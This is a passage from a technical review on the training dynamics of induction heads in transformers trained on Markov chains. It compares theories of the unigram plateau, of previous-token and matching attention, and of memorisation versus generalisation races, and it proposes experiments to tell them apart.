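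It is not negligible with two tokens. Summed over the correlations at all distances, the push from a two-token chain is proportional to 2π(A)π(B) · λ/(1 − λ), which is negative when the chain tends to alternate. This is why matching with an even first layer made the prediction worse for the mostly alternating sequence B A B A A B A B A. The average over the flat prior is still positive, at about 0.114 compared with 0.068 for I alone, because chains that rarely switch tokens push β up much more strongly than alternating chains push it down.

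Near the plateau, the two strengths thus drift upwards at constant rates under plain gradient descent:

- δ grows at about F/(3N) per unit of time.
- β grows at about I · H/(3N) per unit of time.

If we treat the long-run shares of the ten tokens as equal, I is also roughly 0.08. At a context length of 1,024 and a learning rate of 1, β gains about 0.0002 per update and δ about a seventh of that, so the network can leave the plateau without a chance fluctuation.

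### How a steady drift produces a sudden drop

The drop is sudden because the two strengths reinforce each other. While the previous token's weight in the first layer is still small, a positive δ multiplies it by about e^δ, which strengthens the push on β by the same factor. A larger β in turn strengthens the push on δ. Gibson and colleagues include this feedback to first order, with a factor of 1 + δ.

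We can follow the equations a little further by keeping the full factor e^δ and ignoring the direct push on δ. With r = I · H/(3N), the rates are

β grows at r · e^δ, and δ grows at r · β · e^δ.

Dividing the second rate by the first gives δ = β²/2. Both strengths then diverge at time 1.25/r, which is about 6,300 updates for ten tokens and a context of 1,024.

| Updates | β | δ | Fall in loss (nats) |
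|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.00005 |
| 2,400 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.0001 |
| 4,300 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |
| 6,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.003 |
| 6,250 | 3 | 4.5 | 0.05 |

After 95 per cent of the wait, the loss has fallen by 0.003 of the roughly 0.3 nats between the unigram and bigram rules. The last row is a rough guide, because by then the previous token already gets about half of the first layer's attention at position 100, and the formula assumes this share is small. The loss surface that Gibson and colleagues calculated is also nearly flat around the unigram rule, and it drops steeply where both strengths are of order one.

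Matching sets the pace in these equations. Adding back the direct push on δ shortens the wait by less than a tenth.

### Two tests of the theory

In the first test, Gibson and colleagues resampled the second-to-last token of each sequence after generating it. This breaks the link between that token and the answer, which removes the direct push on δ but keeps the longer-range statistics that drive β. δ can then grow only through its coupling to β. Since β grows in proportion to the time t, δ should grow as t². In the small model, β grew as t in both tasks, while δ grew as t in the original task and as t² in the altered one.

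The result supports the explanation of where δ's early growth comes from, but it is weaker evidence about the length of the plateau. By the equations above, the coupling contributes more to δ than the direct push once β passes about a quarter, roughly a fifth of the way through the plateau.

The second test varies the context length. The growth rate of β is proportional to H/N, so the time to the transition should grow as N/log N when the network predicts only the token after the last position. Most experiments train on every position, which averages the growth rate over all context lengths up to N. The rate is higher for short contexts, and the predicted time becomes 2N/(log N)². If the context grows from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the predicted time increases by a factor of 3.2 under the first formula and 2.6 under the second.

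With last-position training, the small model's measured times agreed with N/log N, and so did those of a two-layer transformer without its first feedforward block. Gibson and colleagues then restored the learned embeddings, the query, key and value matrices, and a nonlinear readout. Both formulas still described the measured times when the model used additive position biases and plain stochastic gradient descent. But each fitted curve has a free slope and starting offset, and around a length of 1,000, N/log N is hard to distinguish from N^0.85. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the wait grows somewhat more slowly than N than that it follows the exact logarithm.

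### Where the prediction fails

The scaling law depends on the optimiser. Because AdamW rescales each step, a factor that shrinks all gradients equally, such as (log N)²/N, should cancel. When the network used additive biases and was trained with AdamW on every position, the transition time was about the same at every context length N. When it predicted only the last token, the time still depended on N, which Gibson and colleagues attribute to sampling noise from the small batches of 64 sequences.

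It also fails with rotary encoding, which the theory does not cover. Additive biases give δ a weight of its own, but with rotary encoding the network must produce previous-token attention by adjusting the same matrices that compare the tokens' content.

These exceptions include the best-known experiments. Edelman and colleagues used AdamW with relative position embeddings and trained on every position, which is close to the case where the wait did not depend on N. Gibson and colleagues used AdamW and rotary encoding for their main transformer. The theory suggests why these networks leave the plateau toward the induction head, but its formulas don't predict when they leave.

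The scale of the starting weights also matters. In the small model, β is a single number that the gradient changes directly. In a transformer, it is a product of the embedding, value, key and query matrices, and the same gradient moves the product faster if these matrices are large. With an initial scale of 3, β still grew linearly with time but much faster, and δ gained a visible t² component even in the original task. With a scale of 0.1, neither followed the simple growth laws. This fits the slow escape from saddles where several small factors multiply. β drifts steadily only if the factors start at a reasonable size.

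### Which layer moves first?

Several other analyses calculate how gradients build an induction circuit. Their results differ on which layer changes first, mostly because they set up training differently.

| Analysis | Task | First attention layer to move | What decides the order | Wait when both layers train together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains | second | the gradients | N/log N, or 2N/(log N)² with every position trained |
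| Edelman and colleagues | Markov chains | second | the gradients | none given |
| Muşat and colleagues | item–label pairs | second | the gradients | N² |
| *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* | one hidden pattern of dependence, including Markov chains | first | the training schedule | none given |
| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | Markov chains | first | the training schedule | none given |

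In all three analyses that train both layers together, matching develops before previous-token attention. But in the equations for Markov chains, δ = β²/2, so previous-token attention (δ) overtakes matching (β) when both reach 2, just before the drop. Anyone who compares the two in a trained network could therefore find either one ahead, depending on when they look and which threshold they choose.

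### Why the item–label task takes longer

For a list of N item–label pairs, Muşat and colleagues track the strengths of the readout, matching, and copying of the preceding item, which all start at zero. The network first learns to output an average of everything in the context, because the correct label is part of that average. This corresponds to the unigram stage and takes time of order N. Matching then reaches a strength of one half, followed by copying, both after times of order N². An appendix summary swaps the times for the readout and copying, but the theorem and the detailed proof both give a time of order N² for the full circuit.

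Once the readout has formed, the equations for long contexts are the same as those above, except that the rate r changes from I · H/(3N) to 1/(2N²). Copying still grows β times as fast as matching, so its strength is again β²/2 and reaches one half when β reaches 1.

The number of useful positions explains the difference. In both tasks, when attention is uniform, the first layer gives the preceding token a weight of 1/i at position i, and the second layer gives position i a weight of about one over the context length. In a Markov chain, a fixed fraction of positions follow an earlier copy of the current token, and their contributions add up to about (log N)/N. In the item–label task, only one label is correct. In the theorem, that label is also at the end of the list, where the first layer gives the preceding token the least weight, so its contribution is of order 1/N².

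At a context of about 1,000 tokens, matching therefore starts roughly a hundred times more slowly in the item–label task than in the Markov task with ten tokens. Doubling the context quadruples the wait in the item–label task but multiplies it by about 1.8 in the Markov task with last-position training. The comparison is approximate because the item–label model uses a squared-error loss and idealised, orthogonal inputs.

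Muşat and colleagues suggest that the same dilution could explain an earlier finding that bursty data, in which related items appear close together, help in-context learning emerge. Such data may do so by shortening the effective context.

### What the staged analyses add

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, the first layer's weights change first because the proof trains the layers in stages. The paper's task generalizes a Markov chain by letting each token depend on at most one earlier token, which need not be the one just before it. Which positions depend on which is the same in every sequence, but the transition probabilities change.

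The proof shows that the first layer's gradient contains the chi-squared mutual information between pairs of tokens, a measure of how much one token reveals about the other. For neighbouring tokens in a Markov chain, it is the average over chains of

Σ π(m) (Σ P(m, s)²/π(s) − 1).

This differs from I only in weighting each token by its share rather than its share squared. For two tokens it equals λ², as does F. The three quantities come from different models and layers, but all measure how strongly the chain departs from independent draws.

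Tokens further back influence the current one only through the tokens in between, so they carry no more information about it than the previous token does. In the chain with staying probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the mutual information with the current token is 0.25 for the previous token and 0.06 for the one before that. The largest gradient entries therefore correspond to the previous token, and the first layer learns to attend to it.

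This gradient exists only if the second layer already matches a little. The result thus shows where the first layer goes once matching has begun, but not how long a network with no matching takes to start. The task also draws the last token of every sequence at random, independently of the token before it. This removes the same dependence as the resampling test, so the task's data could not produce the direct push on δ either.

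*What One Cannot, Two Can* proves a similar result for first-order chains. Its reduced model has one first-layer score for each distance and a single matching strength in the second layer. The algorithm trains the distance scores, freezes them, and then trains the matching strength. The proof assumes that the feedforward block already works correctly, and it leaves out layer normalisation during the first stage. The final loss approaches the optimum as the sequence grows. The theorem shows that gradient steps can find both halves of the circuit, but it does not show which half would appear first without a schedule, because the algorithm fixes the order.

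### Is the transition abrupt because of softmax?

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) isolate the first-layer half of the circuit. Their one-layer network has to output the token before each position in a random sequence, so previous-token attention improves the predictions directly, without matching. They calculate which attention pattern is most probable after a given number of training sequences, rather than following the weights over time. They use one number for the strength of even attention and another for the strength of copying.

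With softmax attention, the nearly even pattern is the most probable one up to about 300 sequences in the paper's example. The copying pattern then replaces it, and the loss drops sharply. Near this point the two patterns are separate optima, and the better one switches abruptly, which physicists call a first-order phase transition. With linear attention, which has no softmax, the network first learns to attend evenly, and copying then strengthens gradually as the data increase. Networks trained with Adam showed the same difference between softmax and linear attention.

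Softmax can therefore make one half of the circuit appear suddenly even when it doesn't depend on the other half. In the two-layer Markov task, the feedback between δ and β is a second source of abruptness, and neither theory measures how much each source contributes.

The result doesn't directly give a plateau length, because Lavie and colleagues calculate the effect of data alone. Networks in the Markov task see fresh sequences at every update, so the amount of data and the training time grow together. Lavie and colleagues also point out that a formula for how the plateau length grows with context length can't show whether the change is a true phase transition or a fast but smooth one. The drift equations, for example, describe a smooth change at any finite context length but still produce a loss curve that looks like a jump.

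## Does the unigram stage delay the induction circuit or help it form?

When a network spends most of its training near the unigram rule, that rule may be delaying the induction circuit, or the network may be learning something there that the circuit needs. Edelman and colleagues asked whether the unigram rule helps a network reach the bigram rule or is just a by-product of training, and concluded that it probably slows training.

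Edelman and colleagues express this with varying confidence. In the abstracts of the preprint and the conference paper, they write that the unigram solution "may delay" the bigram solution. In the abstract of a workshop version, they omit the "may". In the full papers, they call the unigram solution a likely distractor, but at the end they leave open how much a simple solution speeds up or slows down a more complex one.

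### Training on chains with less unigram signal

The evidence in the preprint comes from an experiment with two tokens, A and B, in which Edelman and colleagues varied how useful token frequencies were. A parameter p between 0 and 1 controls the chains. The program generates each chain as follows:

1. It draws x uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. It computes μ = x + p(1 − 2x).
3. It draws y uniformly from the range within 0.2 of μ and cuts it off at 0 and 1.
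4. It uses x as the probability of an A after an A and y as the probability of an A after a B, or swaps the two with probability one half.

At p = 0, μ equals x, so the next token has nearly the same distribution after an A as after a B. The tokens are then almost independent, so the unigram rule is almost optimal. At p = 1, μ equals 1 − x, so x and y sum to about 1. The columns of the matrix then also sum to about 1, so the unigram rule does little better than guessing. For example, if x is 0.9, y lies between 0.7 and 1 at p = 0 and between 0 and 0.3 at p = 1.

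The colour scale in the published plot runs in the opposite direction, from 0 for chains without unigram signal to 1 for chains where the unigram rule is optimal, so a colour value corresponds to 1 − p. The second row of the appendix's matrix starts with the probability of leaving B, whereas the proofs use the probability of staying in B. The appendix's second eigenvalue is therefore x − y (or y − x after a swap) instead of the sum of the two numbers minus 1.

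Edelman and colleagues tested all the networks on the original distribution (the flat prior), regardless of which chains they had trained on. The networks trained on chains with little unigram signal reached a low loss much sooner and had no long plateau.

### The first gradient step without unigram signal

The preprint also works out this case in the minimal model, where a matrix W does the matching and a vector v sets where the first layer attends. It assumes that both tokens have the same staying probability a, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the second eigenvalue is λ = 2a − 1.

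On these chains, the first gradient step raises only the diagonal entries of W, which matching needs. Under the flat prior, it also updates the off-diagonal entries, by about a quarter as much as the diagonal ones. The diagonal update is proportional to N times the average of λ/(1 − λ). This average is infinite because chains that almost never switch tokens have λ close to 1, where λ/(1 − λ) grows without limit.

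The infinity arises from taking the sequence length to infinity before averaging over chains. In a sequence of N tokens, correlations extend over at most N positions, so the sum λ + λ² + λ³ + …, which would otherwise give λ/(1 − λ), stops after about N terms. The average of λᵏ is 1/(k + 1) for even k and zero for odd k, so the average of the truncated sum grows only as log N. The push on the diagonal is therefore of order N log N, compared with N² under the flat prior. At N = 100, the first step changes the weights by the following amounts, in units of the learning rate times the starting constant. The flat-prior values are leading terms.

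| Change in the first step | Flat prior | Equal staying probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal entries of W | 78 | 16 |
| Off-diagonal entries of W | 20 | 0 |
| Entry of v for the current position | 5.7 | 0.7 |

The printed result for v is a slight decrease, but it should be a slight increase, because one step of the derivation uses 2a − 2 in place of 2a − 1. Either way, the first training step barely favours the current position. Edelman and colleagues argued that this preference steers the model towards the unigram rule, so its near disappearance fits their account.

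The push on W in the minimal model is a poor guide to which chains train a transformer faster. Without unigram signal, the push points in exactly the right direction but is about five times weaker. That would suggest slower learning, except that most of the push under the flat prior doesn't build matching. The minimal model has no softmax in its second layer, so a larger diagonal entry raises the scores of nearly all positions at once and makes the model's unigram prediction more confident. In a transformer, the second layer's softmax cancels any amount added equally to all scores.

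### Removing one signal strengthens the other

Transitions in chains without unigram signal also carry more information than those in ordinary chains, which could explain the faster training even if the unigram signal is not a distraction.

For two tokens, we can calculate how much more from F and I, the constants in Gibson and colleagues' drift theory that set the early pushes on previous-token attention and matching attention. F is the average of λ², which is 1/6 under the flat prior and 1/3 if the two staying probabilities are equal.

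I is 0.068 under the flat prior. When the two staying probabilities are equal, each token makes up half of every long sequence, so I is half of F, or 1/6.

Learning transitions also lowers the loss more when the staying probabilities are equal. The unigram rule's loss is then ln 2 and the bigram rule's is 0.5, the average entropy of a row, so the difference is 0.193 nats. Under the flat prior, the difference is 0.083 nats.

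At the other end of the preprint's scale, almost no bigram signal is left:

| Training chains, two tokens | F | I | Loss left to gain after the unigram rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint's scale at p = 0 | 0.012 | 0.004 | about 0.006 |
| Flat prior | 0.167 | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Equal staying probabilities | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.193 |

At p = 1, the preprint's chains have the same F as chains with equal staying probabilities, so F changes by a factor of almost 30 along the scale. At p = 0, only 0.006 nats are left to gain, and estimating two probabilities instead of one from 100 tokens adds about 0.005 nats of loss. A network trained there therefore gains almost nothing by learning transitions, whether or not the unigram rule interferes.

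According to the drift equations, these differences affect how long the model stays on its plateau. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 1 and a context of 100, the small model should leave the plateau after about 3.75N/(I · H) updates, where H is again the harmonic sum. This gives about 1,060 updates under the flat prior and about 430 with equal staying probabilities. The two calculations differ only in the strength of the correlations.

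The real advantage of these chains may be even larger, because I counts only the correlation between neighbouring tokens. If we include correlations at all distances, the push on matching at a context length of 100 is about 0.4, compared with 0.11 under the flat prior. Much of this advantage comes from the slow-switching chains that made the preprint's average infinite.

Two things make the comparison less certain. Edelman and colleagues trained with AdamW, which cancels an overall change in gradient size, so the predicted ratio may not apply to their networks. A stronger signal should still help AdamW, because it stands out better against the noise in small batches, but by an unknown amount. The equations also predict that networks trained without unigram signal will stall too, but for a shorter time. They stall at the uniform rule, which on their training chains gives the same predictions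 as the unigram rule in long contexts. The shorter plateau in the preprint's plot fits both explanations.

### A comparison with the same transition data

In the conference version, Edelman and colleagues replace this experiment with a better one that uses three tokens and two extreme kinds of chain. One kind has no unigram signal, and the other has independent tokens, so the unigram rule is optimal in long contexts.

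They trained one set of networks only on chains without unigram signal, and a second set on a random mixture of 75 per cent such chains and 25 per cent chains of independent tokens. The plot of the test loss, measured on random chains of all kinds, shows the number of training chains without unigram signal on its horizontal axis. At any point on that axis, the second set has therefore trained on as many of these chains as the first, plus a third as many chains of independent tokens.

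The extra sequences still slowed convergence in the networks trained on the mixture, although these networks seemed to generalise slightly better to the full distribution afterwards.

The objection about signal strength doesn't explain this result. Chains of independent tokens have F = 0 and I = 0, so in the drift theory they don't push either half of the induction head. They lower the average push per update by a quarter, but the networks make a third more updates for the same number of informative chains. Under plain gradient descent, the two effects cancel exactly. Under AdamW, step rescaling could even make learning faster on the mixture. The observed delay must therefore come from something the theory leaves out, and the usefulness of the unigram rule is the obvious candidate.

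The conflict may lie in the first attention layer, which has only one head. On independent tokens, the model does better if this head averages evenly, since an average over a hundred tokens estimates the frequencies better than one dominated by a single token. But the induction head needs the first-layer head to look only at the previous token. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

The mixture is also a harder task, because the best predictor has to infer from the context which kind of chain produced it, then use the frequencies in one case and the transitions in the other. Learning to do this could take extra time even if the unigram rule did not hinder the induction head. A control with a different kind of uninformative sequence would show how much of the delay comes from such side effects, but Edelman and colleagues report only one mixture.

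### Does the unigram path help the first layer?

In Gibson and colleagues' drift theory, one effect instead helps the induction circuit form. Path B, which carries the first layer's average of the context straight to the output, gives previous-token attention its main direct push during the plateau, although the finished circuit doesn't use this path. They call such biases "fortuitously oriented" towards the induction head.

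The help is real but small, since this push shortens the wait by less than a tenth.

Path B also slows the circuit's formation, and we can estimate by how much from the same equations. On the plateau, path B shares the output equally with paths C and D, but only path C develops into the induction head, and the push on matching is proportional to path C's weight. Without path B, that weight would be 1/2 instead of 1/3, so matching would grow 1.5 times as fast. The wait would then be about a third shorter, minus a small loss because previous-token attention would no longer get a push from path B. In this model, the unigram path therefore seems to delay the circuit more than it helps.

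This estimate assumes that the paths start with equal weights, which Gibson and colleagues chose for convenience, and that the weights stay fixed during the plateau. In their simulations, path D lost its weight because its predictions became worse than the unigram rule's. But path B kept up with path C until path C reached the bigram rule, so the competition lasts for most of the wait.

The traced circuits of their larger network also suggest competition. The first attention layer and the first feedforward block both have to change function for the network to move from the unigram rule to the bigram rule. The bigram stage reads out its answer through the second feedforward block, so it doesn't reuse the unigram readout either.

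In the smaller attention-only networks, the unigram stage may help in a different way. A useful induction head needs three things to grow together: previous-token attention, matching attention, and a readout that turns the second layer's average into a prediction. If all three start very small, they grow extremely slowly. The unigram rule can train the readout on its own, because the readout lowers the loss as soon as it starts to use token frequencies. Only the two attention parts would then still be small during the long plateau. On chains without unigram signal, nothing trains the readout separately, so by this argument learning should be slower. But the networks of Edelman and colleagues learned faster on such chains, perhaps because their random starting weights already gave them a usable readout.

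The conference version of the minimal model seems to offer another argument that the unigram stage helps, but the softmax objection applies here too. When the training data include chains of independent tokens, these chains supply nearly all of the diagonal bias in W that the second step uses to find the previous token. A normalised second layer would cancel most of this effect, and in the drift theory, which includes the softmax, independent tokens have no such effect. The transformers in the mixture experiment also learned more slowly, whereas we would expect faster learning if the independent tokens had prepared the second layer.

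### Stepping stones, rivals and brief suppression

Research on other tasks gives examples of both effects, and some of it shows how to tell them apart.

*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) makes the clearest case that partial solutions can help a network learn the full one. Suppose a network has to learn a function of many inputs, each equal to +1 or −1, and only three of them matter. If the target is the product x₁x₂x₃, no single input or pair of inputs is correlated with it, so the gradient carries almost no information about which inputs to use. If the target is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the network can find x₁ from the first term, then x₂ from the second, then x₃ from the third. Gradient training learns this second function much faster, even though it looks more complicated. The theory measures difficulty by the leap, which is the largest number of new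 inputs the network has to find at once.

A partial solution helps only if it contains a piece of the full one. In the Markov task, the unigram rule contains neither previous-token attention nor matching attention, so a network that has learned it still has to find both. The leap is therefore as large as before, except that the unigram rule may help with the readout. Edelman and colleagues mention this theory as a contrast to their own setting, and the structure of the circuit supports that contrast.

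*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh et al., 2025) found that two strategies can both compete and help each other in the same network. Its transformers had to label an item, either by copying the label from an example in the prompt or by using stored links between items and labels. Copying appeared first, and a strategy that used the stored links to pick among the labels in the prompt later replaced it. But the two strategies shared parts of their circuits, and copying could not appear quickly without the slow growth of its eventual replacement. Strategies whose final predictions compete can therefore still help each other during training. The roles differ in the Markov task, where the early strategy is the one that might help or hinder the later one.

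In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Angelica Chen and co-authors (2023) trained language models to fill in missing words. Early in training, certain attention heads in such models abruptly start to connect grammatically related words. The researchers added a term to the loss that let them encourage or suppress this property. Models that never acquired it failed to develop grammatical abilities. Models in which they suppressed it only briefly ended up better than models trained normally, which suggests that the property had competed with other useful ones.

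The result shows that a trait can be both necessary in the long run and harmful if it takes over too early, and that the effect we see depends on when the trait is suppressed. So far, experiments on Markov chains have only compared networks that had the unigram signal throughout training with networks that had less of it or none.

### Experiments that would separate the two effects

The simplest improvement would be to remove the unigram signal without strengthening the bigram signal. With two tokens, we could dilute the chains with equal staying probabilities with sequences of fair coin flips, which have neither signal. If 41 per cent of the sequences come from the chains and 59 per cent from coin flips, the data match the flat prior closely:

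| Training data | Unigram signal | F | I | Loss left to gain after the unigram rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior | yes | 0.167 | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| 41% equal staying probabilities, 59% coin flips | no | 0.136 | 0.068 | 0.079 |

The match isn't exact, because the long-range correlations in chains that rarely switch tokens still push the network harder toward matching tokens. If networks formed the induction head much sooner on the diluted data than on the flat prior, the unigram signal would probably be the cause. If they took about as long on both, the speed-up in the preprint would have come from stronger transitions.

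Coin flips could also serve as the control that the mixture experiment lacks. A third set of networks could train on 75 per cent chains without unigram signal and 25 per cent coin flips, which are sequences of independent, equally likely tokens. These sequences dilute the data and add noise just as the unigram-only chains do, but the unigram rule doesn't help predict them. Any extra delay with the unigram-only chains would then come from the rule itself.

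Another test would change the network instead of the data. In the small model of Gibson and colleagues, one could fix the weight of path B at zero and train on the flat prior. By the estimate above, the plateau should shorten by about a third. If it grew longer instead, the push on previous-token attention would matter more than the equations suggest. In a full transformer, the equivalent would be to block the connection from the first layer's average to the output during training. The second layer could still compute the unigram rule by attending evenly, so this would remove only one way of computing it.

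One could also give the network the unigram rule from the start, by adding the logarithm of each token's frequency in the context to the network's output. The network would then have to learn only the difference between the unigram and bigram rules. If the unigram stage delays the induction head by occupying the first layer, the head should form sooner with this change. If the stage helps by training a readout that the head later uses, the head should form later, because the readout no longer gets that training.

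One could adapt the brief suppression by Angelica Chen and co-authors by training on the diluted data for a while and then switching to the flat prior. Switching at different times would show whether the unigram rule delays the induction circuit only in the first few hundred updates, when it takes over the first layer, or throughout the plateau. In their conclusion, Edelman and colleagues suggest a similar data curriculum to remove the bias towards the unigram rule.

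Published interventions on induction heads have mostly changed the circuit itself. *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and co-authors, 2022) changed the attention computation so that matching could use the preceding token without a separate first-layer head. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one-layer models then gained an in-context ability that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the transition came earlier. The drift theory leads us to expect this, because at a context length of 100 the first push on matching is about 19 times stronger if previous-token attention is already complete than if the first layer averages evenly. The intervention shows that building the circuit takes time, but not whether the unigram rule adds to that time.

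Researchers can now also control when induction heads form. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that Wang and Murfet (2026) sped up, delayed or prevented the formation of induction heads in a 3-million-parameter language model by weighting some tokens more heavily than others in the training loss. The paper itself suppresses induction throughout training by leaving selected tokens out of the loss. Both methods target the induction head, but re-weighting could also target the unigram stage. In the Markov task, one could give less weight to predictions where the unigram rule already does well, such as those after a common token in a strongly uneven chain, and measure whether the induction head forms earlier. The weights would have to leave the average push on the two halves of the circuit unchanged, or the test would mix up the two signals again.

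## What follows the unigram stage when the training chains are few?

When the training sequences come from a fixed list of K transition matrices, instead of a new matrix for every sequence, a network can store the matrices in its weights, infer from the context which one produced a sequence, and use it to predict. Almost every network still learns the unigram rule first, but the bigram rule is no longer the only one it might learn next.

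### Recognising a chain from its context

A network that recognises chains gives each stored matrix a weight w(k), according to how well chain k explains the context, and averages their predictions:

probability of next token j = Σ w(k) · P_k(current token, j), where the sum runs over the K stored chains.

In bigram recognition, w(k) is proportional to the probability that chain k would produce the observed transitions. In unigram recognition, w(k) is proportional to the probability of the observed tokens if they were independent draws from chain k's stationary distribution. Both methods predict from the full stored transition matrices, so the prediction depends on the current token even in unigram recognition. Park and colleagues call these methods Bi-Ret and Uni-Ret (for retrieval), and Gibson and colleagues call them 2-Mem and 1-Mem (for memorisation).

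For example, suppose the list holds two chains over A and B. In the first, each token repeats with probability 0.9, and in the second with probability 0.1. The sequence B A B A A B A B A switches seven times and repeats once, so it is 9⁶ (about 530,000) times more probable under the second chain. Bigram recognition therefore gives B a probability of 0.9 as the next token. Unigram recognition gives 0.5, because both chains produce A and B equally often. The optimal bigram rule, which doesn't use the list, gives 0.67.

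Recognition needs much less context than the bigram rule because it only has to pick one chain out of K. Under the flat prior, each transition favours the true chain over a wrong one by 1 − 1/C nats on average, which is 0.9 for a ten-token vocabulary. Picking one chain out of 128 takes about ln 128 = 4.9 nats. Token counts supply only roughly 0.08 nats per token, because the stationary distributions of ten-token chains are close to uniform. These rates fit the losses that Gibson and colleagues calculated for ideal predictors with 128 chains. Bigram recognition nears its best loss at about 100 tokens of context, unigram recognition at about 1,000, and the bigram rule at about 10,000.

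Recognition works only for the training chains. On a new chain, a longer context makes it worse, because recognition settles on the nearest stored transition matrix. Park and colleagues show that with many tokens, this matrix is a worse guess than the average of all the stored matrices.

### Four phases

Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on lists of 4 to 2,048 chains, with ten tokens and sequences of length 512. They used two tests to find out which predictor a network resembled.

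The first test shuffles the tokens in the context. This keeps the token counts but destroys the transitions, so it hurts only networks that use transitions. The second test gives the network a sequence from a new chain and computes the transition matrix implied by its predictions. It then measures the distance from this matrix to the nearest matrix on the training list, and to the nearest one on a freshly drawn list of the same length. A network that has stored none of the training matrices should be about equally far from both.

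Together, the tests divided the runs into four phases, one for each predictor. Networks used token counts early in training and transitions later. They relied on recognizing the chain when there were few training chains, and estimated these statistics from the context when there were many.

Some networks trained on lists of medium length learned to generalise and then lost the ability. With 128 chains, an induction head formed after about 600 updates, and the error fell on both listed and new chains, but the error on new chains later rose again. To explain this, Park and colleagues fitted the networks' predictions on listed chains with a weighted mixture of the four predictors. In a run with 64 chains, the weight moved from the unigram rule to the bigram rule, and after about 1,000 updates it began to move slowly to bigram recognition. Applying the same weights to new chains reproduced the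 rise in error.

The order of the phases also depended on the design of the network and the data:

- With learned position embeddings instead of rotary ones, a network trained on 128 chains used unigram recognition long before either of the predictors that use transitions.
- With vectors of 256 numbers instead of 64, the bigram rule appeared only from about 1,024 chains, 16 times as many as before.
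- When each token also encoded the latest transition, the unigram recognition phase disappeared, because counting tokens then amounts to counting transitions.
- With two tokens, the bigram rule almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

The last result is weaker than it looks, because recognizing a matrix from the list and applying the bigram rule give nearly the same predictions. The 2,048 two-token matrices in the list cover the possible matrices at a spacing of about 0.02, and a context of 512 tokens determines each staying probability only to within about 0.03.

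### Two thresholds

Gibson and colleagues mapped the same phases and measured where they change. Early in training, the networks' output was closest to the unigram rule for essentially every list length. What came next depended on K:

| Chains on the list | Next after the unigram rule | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | unigram recognition | a gradual move to bigram recognition |
| About 94 to 7,000 | bigram rule, through an abrupt drop in loss | bigram recognition |
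| More than about 7,000 | bigram rule | no further change expected |

To find the lower threshold, they searched for the shortest list on which an induction head formed within 10,000 updates, as judged by the matching score. At K = 94, they trained 64 networks with different random seeds. Most either formed an induction head early or had not formed one after 50,000 updates. Above the threshold, K did not affect when the induction head formed.

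The upper threshold is an extrapolation. Gibson and colleagues measured how long networks kept the bigram rule before their training loss fell below what that rule can achieve. With K training chains, this time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², so a network with 4,000 chains would keep the rule about four times as long as one with 1,000. A second estimate uses the share of chains that a network eventually memorises, which falls steadily beyond about 256 chains and would reach zero near 5,000.

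The model has to change little to move from the unigram rule to unigram recognition. In both, the first attention layer averages evenly over the context. For recognition, the feedforward blocks also have to combine that average with the current token and recall a transition matrix. Moving to an induction head, by contrast, requires changing the first layer.

Bigram recognition instead uses the two-layer circuit without matching, and the second layer's even average summarizes the chain. To test this, Gibson and colleagues replaced the summary from one sequence with the summary from a sequence generated by another chain, and the network then predicted from the other chain's transition matrix.

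### A race between circuits

Gibson and colleagues explain the lower threshold as a race. In their simplified picture, the network mixes the predictions of two circuits, a and b:

prediction = θ · a + (1 − θ) · b,

where a and b are the probabilities that the circuits give to the correct next token, and θ is a gate between 0 and 1. Training raises θ when a is larger than b. It also multiplies the gradient that reaches circuit a by θ, and the gradient that reaches circuit b by 1 − θ. The circuit that is ahead therefore gets more weight, and the other one learns more slowly.

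Suppose unigram recognition gives the correct token a probability of 0.3, and the unfinished induction head gives it 0.12. If the gate weights them equally, the combined probability is 0.21, and the induction head's gradient includes a factor of 0.5/0.21 = 2.4. If the gate gives 90 per cent of the weight to unigram recognition, the combined probability is 0.28 and the factor drops to 0.1/0.28 = 0.35. The induction head then learns about a seventh as fast, even though it might have ended up as the better predictor.

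The list length K matters because recognition takes longer to learn when there are more matrices to store, while the weak drifts that form the induction head don't depend on K. A real transformer has no single gate, and its circuits share parts, so this picture is only a guide to what should happen when one circuit speeds up or slows down. Gibson and colleagues tested these predictions in two ways.

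The first test cut the gradient of previous-token attention to a tenth without changing the network's predictions, and the threshold roughly doubled. The drift equations for plain gradient descent predict that slowing this half of the circuit tenfold lengthens the wait only about threefold, so a moderate shift in the threshold is reasonable.

The second test indicated which chain had produced each sequence by adding a learned vector for that chain to the input of the second feedforward block. The threshold rose about tenfold. Separate checks showed that each change mainly affected its target circuit. The first test is cleaner because it changes neither the data nor the available solutions, whereas the second also makes the task easier, since the network no longer has to recognise the chain.

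The idea of a race comes from *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024), which studies a task without Markov chains. A one-layer transformer sees N labelled items and must label a repeat of one of them. The items and their labels come from a fixed list of K pairs, so the network can memorise the labels or copy the right one from the context.

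In their model, the copying circuit grows at a rate proportional to c/N, where c is the average probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label. The value of c starts at one half and falls towards zero as the network memorises. If c falls fast enough, the copying circuit never forms.

The theory predicts that the time needed to learn copying is proportional to N. In the experiments, the time to memorise a list of K pairs grew as K^0.7. The two times are therefore equal at a threshold K that grows as N^1.43, close to the measured exponent of 1.41. The network could memorise lists well beyond the threshold of about 10,000 pairs, so limited storage can't explain why it switched to copying.

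Nguyen and Reddy also found a case where a frequency signal helps. If a context contains more positive than negative labels, the repeated item is slightly more likely to have a positive label. This pushes the copying circuit's readout in the right direction. When every context had equal numbers of both labels, this signal was absent and far fewer networks learned to copy. A unigram stage could train the induction head's readout in a similar way.

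### A trade-off between fit and complexity

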